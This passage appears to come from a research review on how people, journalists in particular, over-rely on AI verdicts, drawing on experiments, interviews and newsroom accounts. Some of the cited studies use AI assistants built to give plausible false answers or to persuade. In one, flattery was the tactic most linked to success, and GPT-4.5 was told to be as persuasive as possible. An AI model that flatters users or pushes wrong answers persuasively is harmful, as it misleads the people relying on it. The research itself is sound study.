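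Many participants may have had reasonable grounds for trusting the chatbot, since chatbots can answer many questions about films correctly and the published procedure mentions no warning that this one would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that, because the tool was unreliable, accepting its advice cannot have been sensible delegation.

In Studies 2 to 4, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten, and declining cost nothing, so participants could expect to gain by answering if they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If those ratings are read as probabilities, choosing to answer was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was being so confident, since only 17% of their answers were correct. An editor in that position would not feel that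 she was skipping a check, because she would think she already knew the answer.

### When the evidence is one click away

Reporters can usually consult evidence beyond the tool's answer, and so could the participants in one experiment. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in Britain and the United States about YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. The videos were on the same screen as the questions. One group had only the videos, and the others also had an assistant, running on Gemini 3 Flash, that could process them. The assistant gave some of these people accurate answers throughout. It gave the rest accurate answers for two rounds and then, without notice, plausible but false ones in the third.

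In that third round, people who had not watched the passage containing the answer were right about 20% of the time. Their accuracy was 29 points lower on videos of under a minute, and about 32 points lower on videos of one to five minutes, than that of people who had no AI and also skipped the passage. Among people who had watched the passage, the drops were 9 and 5 points. Average confidence stayed close to 4.5 out of 5 in all groups.

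The researchers did not decide who watched the footage, so part of this gap may exist because careful people watch more and believe less. A few participants did become suspicious. For short videos, the share who asked the assistant and then went to the relevant footage was 15.7% when its answers were false and 7.9% when they were accurate. For long videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%.

This experiment comes closest to the situation of an editor who has a clip and an AI summary of it. Møller and colleagues stress that their result reflects trust that participants built up over earlier rounds, when the AI was helpful. A newsroom whose detector has been right for months is in a similar position, but its detector probably won't suddenly start failing on every item.

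### Which mechanisms researchers have tested

The best-supported explanation for why people accept wrong AI answers is that it saves effort. Møller and colleagues randomly assigned people to short or long videos. In the round with false answers, people answered 45% of questions without seeing the relevant passage when the videos were short, and 60% when they were long. This fits the experiment mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more work. The saving doesn't have to be large, since people often missed the passage even in the short videos, which took less than a minute to watch.

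Fluency may also matter. Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a smooth, complete answer makes people feel they know enough, so the doubt that would have led them to check never arises. They did not vary how fluent the answers were, however, and they acknowledge that simple trust in the AI would produce the same results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this explanation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which compared a conversation with a language model to a single line giving the assistant's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, but they also contained arguments, replies to objections and flattery, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

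Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, wrote hesitant, neutral and emphatic versions of the same AI answers, with either few or many facts and citations, and showed them to 304 people. Detailed answers in a neutral tone, the model's default, changed beliefs most. Emphatic answers also moved people towards the AI's view but made fewer of them change sides.

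All the fact-checks in that experiment were correct, so it measured how persuasive the answers were, not how often people accept errors. Participants were right 80% of the time after seeing a fact-check, up from 63%. Some resisted the correct advice, and some misread the AI's verdict.

Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. This seems to conflict with the ChatGPT headline experiment, where uncertain answers increased belief in false claims. Perhaps hedging makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise trust, but more likely to believe a headline they would otherwise dismiss. No experiment here compares the two situations directly.

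Møller and colleagues cite a large US experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral in which reference links raised people's trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented. In the interviews, news readers scanned for familiar outlets and left the links closed. Together, these findings make unopened citations a plausible reason for accepting errors, but neither study measured how many wrong verdicts people accepted because of them.

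It is also unclear how much depends on the adviser being a machine. Jones and colleagues found that people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers made their own arguments, so the models may simply have argued better. The puzzle, film and video experiments had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person, so some of the over-reliance they found could be ordinary anchoring.

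### What payment, feedback and explanations change

In their third study, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong.

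The improvement is smaller than it looks because payment and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 in the motivated group, where more people would have answered correctly without it. The difference between 12 and 19 is uncertain because the figures without the chatbot come from one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that motivation made wrong advice harmless.

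Payment without feedback had a smaller effect in the film experiments. Among participants with AI, those who were paid gave 5 to 7 more correct answers per hundred than those who were not. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Their share of "I don't know" answers was about 6 points higher in Studies 3 and 4 but barely higher in Study 2.

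People may need feedback to learn whether an AI assistant is reliable. Jones and colleagues had people discuss questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so they could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant to trust.

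Even feedback on the AI's errors did not always stop people from accepting its answers. In the first of these experiments, 123 students discussed questions about physics, probability and logic with GPT-4.5. Some of them saw it get four answers in a row wrong. On a fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 61% of these students still switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, an instruction that ordinary fact-checking tools are not given.

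Explanations can help or harm fact-checking. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which AI support, especially with written explanations, brought online workers close to journalists' accuracy in fact-checking. In another study they describe, misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. In the puzzle studies, the wrong answers all came with a rationale, and most people who read them accepted them.

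### What carries over to journalists

A reporter generally consults a tool because, like the participants, she doesn't know the answer. She also rarely learns afterwards whether the tool was right, so her situation is closer to that of the groups without feedback. Journalistic training gives her no obvious way to tell from the wording alone that a plausible date or name is wrong.

Training may still help by making journalists look at the evidence. In the video experiment, people who had seen the relevant footage did only slightly worse when the assistant gave false answers. In the puzzle studies, wrong advice had less effect on people who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a reasoning test, and more effect on people who trusted AI more. Journalists might differ from the public in any of these traits, but none of these experiments compared the two groups.

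A reporter's reputation is a much larger stake than a payment of ten or twenty cents. A reporter whose byline is on a false death toll may face a correction, an angry family and a conversation with her editor. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether reputational stakes would have a larger effect than their payments. Newsrooms also reward being first, which those payments did not.

All the participants decided alone, whereas a reporter's copy normally goes to an editor. A colleague who phones the fire service might catch the error, but one who sees the same verdict might consider the matter settled. These experiments can't show which happens more often.

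The acceptance rates don't transfer directly either. The AI was wrong about half the time in the puzzle studies and nearly always in the film studies, far more often than a tool a newsroom would keep. Journalists might accept a larger share of a better tool's errors, because experience would have given them good reason to trust it. Most of these experiments also lasted only one session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is an exception that followed people for four weeks, but it is mainly relevant to whether they learn to judge news without the AI.

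## How journalists and fact-checkers use AI checks

Very few studies have observed how journalists respond to AI verdicts that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The main exception is a role-playing study of 24 American journalists. Most other research on the profession consists of interviews, in which people generally say they distrust AI tools and make the decisions themselves. The journalists in the role-play were mostly careful too, but a few relied on the tool too much.

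### A role-play about breaking news

For *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues had journalists role-play breaking-news scenarios in which it was hard to tell whether a video was authentic. The journalists could use DeFake, a deepfake detector that the researchers had built for newsrooms and that could be wrong. The method comes from Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a situation, players say what they do, and the game master tells them what happens next.

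Radio reporter Scott Morgan was the first journalist to try an early version, during the 2020 US election campaign, and he described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played an editor at a large news agency whose colleague showed him a tweet from Elon Musk's verified account announcing that Musk was stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan tried Tesla's front office but couldn't reach the right person. An imaginary contact at the company knew nothing about it, and the supposed successor's account had posted only one tweet.

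Throughout the game, Morgan could press one of three buttons to publish the story as real, publish it as fake or publish nothing. While he waited, retweets increased and Tesla's shares fell 5%. Then the same account posted that it had been hacked. Morgan agreed to run a story about the hack, although he still hadn't found anyone at Tesla who could confirm it. The story turned out to be correct, but he felt that he had merely guessed well.

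In an ordinary test of deepfake detection, people look at a clip and say whether it is fake, with no penalty for waiting. In this study, waiting also had consequences, and the researchers could see whom journalists tried to contact first, when they used the detector and what they did with its result.

Morgan's other two scenarios involved possibly fake videos of Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known COVID adviser, and of a former campaign manager for Joe Biden. DeFake rated both as probably fake, and he had already found the circumstances odd. He thought he did better in these rounds. But even without the detector, he might well have refused to publish either video, so his decisions don't show how much he relied on it.

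### Sources first, then the detector

The 24 journalists in the full study generally started with traditional methods such as contacting established sources. They sometimes used a deepfake detector after they hit barriers such as a lack of time, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They checked videos more thoroughly when the social or political impact was high. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

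A journalist who uses the detector last depends on it less often, but she uses it mainly on videos that her other methods could not settle. If nobody has called her back about a video, the detector's verdict may be the only evidence she has, leaving her nothing to check it against. The detector may also be least accurate on these videos. Sohrawardi warns that poor lighting and heavy compression can affect accuracy, and a clip that a witness filmed at night and strangers forwarded many times is likely to have both problems.

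Checking important stories more carefully makes sense when time is short, but it means routine clips get less checking. A fake video of a head teacher may ruin that person's life even if it has little political impact.

Relying on a detector because it agrees with one's first impression can be reasonable if one investigates when the two disagree. Suppose a journalist's first impressions are right 70% of the time and her detector is right 90% of the time, on fakes and genuine videos alike, and she investigates only disagreements. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 34% of videos and are both wrong on 3%. Assuming her investigations always find the truth, she gets only that 3% wrong, compared with 10% if she always followed the detector.

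However, their mistakes are probably related. A badly lit but genuine video may look fake to her for the same reason that the detector flags it. In the worst case, she misjudges every video that the detector gets wrong, so they never disagree about those videos and she still gets 10% wrong. Agreement also means little if she saw the detector's result before forming her own impression.

"A few" of 24 participants can't show how common over-reliance is among journalists. If "a few" meant three, the rate would be 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 32%. That interval doesn't account for any differences between these participants and other journalists.

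Sohrawardi later also ran the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicions about a video affected how journalists used the tool. He concluded that automation bias and confirmation bias were prevalent, a stronger claim than the earlier finding about a few participants.

Automation bias and confirmation bias are hard to tell apart when the detector and the journalist agree. A reporter who doubts a video and stops checking once the detector flags it may be deferring to the tool or welcoming support for what she already thought. Her response when the detector contradicts her is better evidence of which bias is affecting her.

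The game could have made journalists either more or less careful than they are at work. Morgan said it was easier to be suspicious because he knew the researchers would keep sending him trick stories. But sources in the game answer the phone only if the game master allows it, so a player may run out of other evidence sooner than a reporter with good contacts. The researchers had an interest in DeFake's success but still argued for releasing such detectors more cautiously and training their users, which makes their finding of over-reliance more credible.

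### What professionals say about the tools

In interviews, fact-checkers say they are quite cautious, especially about detectors of AI-generated content. Fengler's *Fact-checking* (2026) reports on a study, presented at a German conference, in which fact-checkers called these tools unreliable and found results such as "60–70% AI-generated" hard to communicate. A reader could easily think this means two-thirds of the picture is artificial. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* describes how, in February 2024, two researchers at the human-rights organisation WITNESS compared detectors popular among journalists. The researchers considered the tools a good starting point alongside other ways of verifying images, but they too found the results difficult to interpret.

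Fact-checkers want to see how a tool reached its verdict. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals from five continents and asked them to talk through a claim they had recently worked on. The participants wanted explanations that traced the system's reasoning, pointed to specific evidence, and made clear what was uncertain or missing. They paid so much attention to confidence scores that the researchers added questions about how participants interpreted the scores.

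Such explanations would not necessarily make journalists more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations from an automated disinformation detector helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists. Perhaps the journalists already knew what the explanations told them or didn't believe them. The result suggests that findings about how explanations affect the public may not apply to journalists.

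They had good reason for their distrust. In another study that Warren and colleagues cite, professional journalists evaluated a tool for judging claims and reported that it classified only 59% of them correctly and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Today's best systems do much better on settled facts, so some of the caution that researchers recorded in 2024 was a response to worse tools. But a fact-checker whose system is wrong once in fifty answers, rather than once in two, has to keep checking without frequent mistakes to remind her.

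Fact-checkers also insist that people stay in charge. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professionals at 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some put questions to a chatbot, while others had helped to develop in-house systems or chatbots for the public. They described language models as assistants in work that people lead, and complained of invented facts, sources they couldn't trace and uneven performance across languages. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also draws on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, possibly the same people. They thought that AI systems that write notes for Community Notes, a scheme in which users of a social media platform add context to misleading posts, could support professional fact-checking but not replace it.

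AI can be the last check on work led by a person. In interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations for *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), fact-checkers envisaged using AI for quality assurance during editing, when it would look for mistakes in a person's fact-check. An editor who checks less carefully because the software found nothing may make an error of omission by missing a mistake that the software also missed.

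Dutch journalists describe a similar approach in ordinary newsrooms. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 editors, reporters and innovation managers. The interviewees were writing guidelines and revising them as the technology changed, trying out tools to see whether they needed them, and assessing what the tools could and couldn't do. The researchers argue that journalists protect their professional authority by supervising AI.

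That argument is also a reason to treat the interviews with some care. If supervising AI is part of what makes someone a journalist, few will tell a researcher that they pasted in an AI answer without reading it. Fengler likewise describes human control as central to fact-checkers' professional identity.

The study that Fengler describes also compared fact-checkers' views with the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations and found no fundamental discrepancy. The guidelines emphasise human oversight, accountability and transparency, and often prohibit automated production of content. Fact-checkers don't regard these rules as an imposition from management. But the study compared stated views with written guidelines, and the two could match even if everyone skipped the check when busy.

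### Reporters who are not fact-checkers

Most of these interviews were with specialists, whose job is to question claims. Local reporters may be quite different. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2026) reports interviews with 21 journalists at local and regional newspapers in western Germany, all of whom covered hard news such as politics, health or the economy. The journalists used AI mainly for help with text, seldom for working with data, and had limited awareness of its capabilities. They still thought it could help with fact-checking and content verification.

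Such reporters don't use AI fact-checks, so they can't over-rely on them. They would risk it if they started using them while still holding the belief described in the paper's title, that AI can do more than it can. They might then be less guarded than the fact-checkers in the other interviews. Some of their optimism may come from the interviews, in which the researchers showed them videos of two prototypes.

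Many journalists also rely less on specialist verification tools than the interviews with fact-checkers might suggest. Sorrentino and colleagues note that journalists often prefer familiar tools such as Google because in-house tools are hard to learn or don't fit editorial routines. A journalist who tells an interviewer that she never uses AI for verification may still read the AI-written summary at the top of her search results.

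### How distrust and over-reliance can coexist

A journalist can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular verdict. She may believe that chatbots make things up, but on deadline she has to judge one answer, which gives a plausible date and fits what she remembers. In Skitka's flight experiment, students underestimated how often their aid was right and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

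A journalist's distrust of AI may also be selective. She may reject detector scores but accept a chatbot's summary of a court ruling because it reads like something a colleague would write. Or she may question only the verdicts that surprise her, as the role-play suggests some journalists do. She would remember the times she questioned a verdict, because doing so took effort and sometimes exposed a mistake, and she would cite them to an interviewer.

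Even occasional lapses in checking can let errors through. Suppose a fact-checker gets 20 AI verdicts a week, checks 18 and accepts the other two because she is busy. If one verdict in ten is wrong and the ones she skips are typical, she accepts a wrong verdict about once every five weeks. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that she checks nine out of ten. She might also believe that she has never accepted a wrong one, because she would learn of a mistake only if somebody complained.

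Interviews can't settle whether caution or over-reliance is more common, mainly because interviewees can't report errors they failed to notice. They can describe their routines, their reasons and what they want from a tool, and Warren and colleagues got closer to actual practice by asking about a recent claim. People who agree to spend an hour discussing AI and verification have also probably thought about it more than their colleagues have.

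Distrust can also cause errors. A picture editor who ignores all AI detectors will sometimes publish a fake that one had correctly flagged. A fact-checker who says she doesn't trust these tools may be relying on them appropriately or ignoring useful warnings. To tell which, a researcher would need to know when the tools were right.

### Observing the work itself

Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu (2025), in *AI-Generated Misinformation*, combined 13 interviews with an analysis of 136 verification articles that fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom published in 2023 and 2024. Such articles can record which detection methods fact-checkers say they used on real claims, so they are better evidence of practice than general statements of principle. But they can't show which checks fact-checkers skipped, or which fakes they wrongly judged genuine and so never wrote about.

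*Developing Story* (2024) examines conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that were traced to two news agencies in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A log records what a journalist asked and what the model answered, and comparing it with the published article can reveal whether the journalist used the answer. It doesn't record other checks, such as a phone call made before publication. The paper also acknowledges that its findings may not apply beyond those two agencies.

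Ethnographers can watch fact-checkers work, including the phone calls they make, and may notice shortcuts that people would not think to mention in an interview. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) reports on one such study, begun in 2022, of 35 fact-checkers and editors at a major European fact-checking institution. But when someone accepts an AI verdict, the observer usually doesn't know whether it is correct either, and people may be more careful with a researcher sitting beside them.

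Milner and colleagues developed their verification assistant in regular design sessions with journalists and fact-checkers. Neither this collaboration nor the number of people who use the assistant shows how often users accept a wrong result.

### The missing experiment

No randomised experiment seems to have measured how many wrong AI verdicts working journalists accept, with journalists who had no AI as a comparison group. One may have appeared in a journal that few people in the field read, but researchers who write about over-reliance in newsrooms generally cite studies of the public or of other professions.

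Such an experiment would need working journalists, claims the researchers already knew to be true or false, and evidence that participants could find if they looked. The researchers would randomly assign journalists to work with or without the tool. They would also randomly choose which claims got a wrong verdict, so that these were no harder to check than the rest. Most verdicts would have to be right, because journalists would probably stop using a tool that failed half the time. Some wrong verdicts should call false claims true and others call true claims false, since reporters may drop a true story more readily than they publish a false one, or the reverse.

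A third group could receive the same verdicts attributed to a colleague, to separate automation bias from ordinary anchoring. Participants should also be able to publish, hold or drop each story, as in the role-play. The researchers should record whom participants phone and which links they open, to distinguish reporters who never looked at the other evidence from those who looked and discounted it.

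Recruiting enough participants would be the main obstacle. Suppose 20% of journalists would publish a certain false claim without the tool, and a wrong verdict of "true" would raise this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 80 journalists in each group. If the verdict raised the figure only to 30%, they would need about 290 in each. Testing several wrong verdicts per person would reduce these numbers, but a journalist who spots the first error may distrust the tool from then on.

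Researchers have struggled to recruit far fewer people than that. Warren and colleagues advertised through professional mailing lists, social media and an international fact-checking conference. They received more than 200 spurious responses and 31 genuine ones, which led to ten interviews. Election campaigns that summer may have made recruitment harder. But the Reuters Institute got 1,004 British journalists to complete a questionnaire, so a few hundred might agree to a one-hour exercise if their employers gave them the time and the researchers paid them.

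One session would still not show what happens after months with a tool that is nearly always right. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a 14-week simulated newsroom in which five journalism students made news videos with an AI tool and the researchers supported them as an editor would. Researchers could run a similar newsroom with professionals and introduce a wrong verdict in the first week and another in the twelfth, without any risk of publishing a falsehood. This would be expensive, and several newsrooms would probably have to share the cost.

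## What deadlines and workload change

A realistic test of journalists would also need a realistic deadline, and time pressure can mean three things. A reporter may have two minutes to decide about one video. She may have all day but forty items to check. Or she may have no fixed limit but know that a rival will publish first if she makes another phone call.

A short deadline, a heavy workload or a competing outlet could each lead a journalist to accept a wrong verdict. If she has two minutes, she can read the tool's answer but probably can't reach the fire service to check it. If she has forty items, she can check only some of them properly, and she may get tired. If a rival is working on the same story, she has time to call, but the rival may publish first while she does. Researchers have often tested short time limits on single decisions. The evidence on workload comes mostly from newsroom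 accounts, and the closest thing to a test of competition is an experiment that paid people for quick answers.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

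The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong AI advice. In another 29, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake.

Participants abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.79 points, compared with 19.42 without it.

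Both comparisons involve few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from about −4 to 4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 11%. The gap in error size is 8.4 points, with an interval of roughly −4 to 21 even if every case is independent. Rosbach and colleagues give only descriptive statistics here, which summarise these 38 cases but can't establish that a countdown would make other experts' errors larger.

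Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, because estimates of this kind vary a lot, and no group judged the images twice unaided to show how many. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the 80% of wrong answers that people copied in the puzzle studies.

A firmer result is based on nearly all the estimates. The researchers measured how far experts moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. At those averages, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would settle on about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it. This modest change is about as large as the difference between one band of professional experience and the next, with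 more experienced experts relying less on the AI.

Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. Their average error was 13.55 points without it and 11.74 with it. Under the countdown, these errors rose to 15.29 and 12.23 points.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, analysed what appears to be the same experiment for signs of confirmation bias. Experts relied more on the AI when it agreed with their own mistaken estimates, but this pattern was weaker under time pressure. A few journalists in the role-play likewise over-relied on a detector mainly when it matched their first impression. If time pressure affects journalists as it did these experts, such users might also accept verdicts that contradict their first impression when a deadline is tight.

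### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments mostly tested members of the public. Time pressure made people accept more wrong advice in some of them but not in others. The order of events may explain part of the difference.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people use logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw two on-screen clocks, one for the whole 20-minute session and one for the suggested minute per alien.

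The clocks raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% when people saw the AI's answer first. When people had to answer before seeing it, over-reliance rose from 36% to 44%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found that people with less time accepted more errors. After some practice, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing an AI's prediction. For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction. Participants accepted 52% of these false predictions when they had ten seconds per student and 33% when they had 25 seconds. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI about one time in ten, whatever the time limit. The extra time therefore helped them reject errors without making them more likely to reject the AI's other predictions.

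Shaw and Nave found no such effect in their second study, in which 485 people solved the reasoning puzzles with a chatbot available. People with a 30-second limit opened the chatbot about as often as people with no limit, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate.

| Share of wrong AI answers that people accepted | More time or no clock | Less time |
|---|---|---|
| Student results, AI's answer shown first | 33% | 52% |
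| Alien medicines, AI's answer shown first* | 41% | 59% |
| Alien medicines, own answer first* | 36% | 44% |
| Reasoning puzzles, chatbot on request | 75% | 72% |

*Includes second-best answers.

One explanation is that hurried people settle for whichever answer takes the least effort. They take the AI's answer if it is already on the screen, but if they have already given their own, they may keep it because changing it takes more thought. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving people less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, also describes people becoming more likely to switch to an AI's recommendation when they had more time. In the reasoning puzzles, people accepted so many of the chatbot's errors without a time limit that adding one could hardly have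 raised the rate much further.

This would make a tight deadline riskier for a reporter who opens the AI tool first than for one who has already spoken to the fire service. But it is only a partial explanation. Earlier research on automated aids also found mixed results, and the tasks differed in many ways besides the order of events.

Swaroop and colleagues found that the tendency to over-rely on AI was fairly stable. People who copied many errors in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without the clocks, so time pressure also doesn't seem to create two types of user. The study's two groups were equal in size only because the researchers split participants in half by over-reliance. The less reliant half did better than either the AI alone or people without AI, while the over-relying half generally did no better than the AI alone. A newsroom's average could therefore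 hide a few reporters who accept most of a tool's mistakes.

People can also keep hurrying after a deadline has passed. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Over-reliance on answers shown first was 56% with the clocks and 51% without, not a clear difference. But participants who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared. If reporters do the same, a routine they learn on breaking news may carry over to less urgent stories. Nobody has tested this over weeks or months.

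### When AI helps people who are short of time

Under time pressure, over-reliance on AI can rise sharply while accuracy hardly falls. In the larger alien experiment, time pressure cut the accuracy of people without AI from 66% to 51%. When people saw the AI's answer first, their accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, and they took 41 seconds per alien instead of 76. The AI's benefit rose from 11 percentage points to 23, even though people accepted more of its mistakes. They had less time to work out the answer themselves, and the AI was right often enough to make up for it.

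A task closer to reporting gave a similar result. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness, then asked them to make a decision about a civic problem and defend it in an essay. With ten minutes, participants who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began without one, but with 30 minutes, those who began without one did better. With 30 minutes, those who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents.

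The extra 20 minutes did little to help people who had the model from the start. Giving a reporter more time may therefore not help much if the reporter has already used an AI tool to frame the story.

Neither experiment shows that a hurried reporter can safely publish an AI verdict. The essay scores measured how well people used evidence and arguments, and the researchers did not plant errors in the model's answers. A news story that makes ten sound points but reports a false death toll still needs a correction. In the alien experiment, mistakes of the same kind all counted equally, but newsroom mistakes differ in how much harm they do.

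### Paying for speed

Under competition, unlike a countdown, a reporter can still choose to wait. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 people a mild version of that choice as they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first answered alone, then saw the opinion of an AI that was right on half of the reviews, after which they could change their answers. A correct answer earned 50 cents, but for some reviews only if it came within 30 seconds.

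The speed bonus did the most harm when the AI's opinion came with a written explanation. People became worse at both adopting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They also rushed more than they had to, averaging about 20 seconds per review when they could have used 30. ChatGPT had written the explanations to justify whichever answer the AI gave, so wrong opinions came with a rationale too.

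Penalizing mistakes didn't help much. When participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, those given written explanations became, if anything, slightly worse at keeping a correct judgement when the advice was wrong. A newsroom that responds to errors only with harsher punishment may make reporters anxious without improving their checks.

These participants had no rival, and no rumour spread while they were thinking. A reporter in a real race also has to weigh what she would lose by delaying. Suppose a verdict has a chance *p* of being wrong, a phone call would expose a share *d* of wrong verdicts, publishing a falsehood does harm *c*, and making the call means giving up a lead worth *g*. If those are her only considerations, she should skip the call when *g* is greater than *p* × *d* × *c*. With *p* at 5% and *d* at 80%, she should skip it if the value of the lead is more than 4% of the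 harm an error would do. If a better tool reduces *p* to 1%, that threshold falls to 0.8%.

A more accurate tool therefore gives her a stronger reason to skip the call, and sometimes she will be right to. But much of the harm from a false death toll falls on people outside the newsroom, such as the workers' families. If she considers only the harm to her employer, she will skip too many calls.

Competition probably also makes reporters accept a verdict of "true" more readily than one of "false", because they can then publish at once. They have more reason to question a "false" verdict, since accepting it means losing a story. None of these experiments tested this.

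### What a check costs, and who pays

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. The same is true of much newsroom work. An editor may have no deadline for a particular item but only three minutes for it, because thirty others are waiting.

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three news organisations how much time human review takes. None had measured it, but Jan Stian Vold, development editor at the regional daily Bergens Tidende, gave him estimates. Reporters there publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter who wrote the original needs a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the short version, which would take three to five minutes to write by hand.

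By those estimates, the reporters together save between 15 minutes and just over an hour and a half a day. An editor also spends a minute or two on each short version, which reduces the time saved unless one written by hand would have taken the editor as long.

Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has missed the main point. He says invented facts are very rare, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. These are one editor's impressions, and they leave out any errors that nobody noticed. Trattner, a professor in Bergen, discloses that the newspaper and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund his research centre. Someone in Schibsted's AI unit told him that invented content was "surprisingly common" in AI output generally.

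Checking an AI summary takes little time at Bergens Tidende because the reporter already knows what it should say. If the AI wrote that officials had confirmed twelve deaths at the chemical plant, the reporter who had phoned the fire service would spot the mistake in perhaps three seconds, because the spokesman had refused to give a number. A night editor who had not made the call might need twenty minutes to find the reporter's notes, reach her at home or phone the fire service again.

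A reporter using an AI fact-check is usually in the same position as the night editor, with no reporting of her own to compare the verdict with. The Bergen figures are therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify the verdict.

Trattner makes a similar comparison with office work, citing a survey in which 1,150 American employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. The figure is self-reported and the documents were generally longer, but the person who had to fix the problem was often not the one who knew the material.

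### More than fifty stories a day

AI can also increase the number of items that need checking. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one writer's name on the business site Quartz on 8 October, and put the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day. Waugh inferred that the writer relied heavily on AI. Most of the site's AI-assisted content was rewritten from other sources.

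Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day with no breaks leaves just over nine minutes for each. The average article would be about 385 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading it and one source of the same length would take a little over three minutes. That leaves six minutes to find the story, produce the text and check it. A single five-minute phone call would use most of that time.

The writer may work longer hours, and rewriting a published story takes less work than reporting a new one. The count also doesn't show that the articles contain more errors than other journalism. But at that pace, independent verification can't be routine. Reading each article once could still satisfy a rule that a person must review every article.

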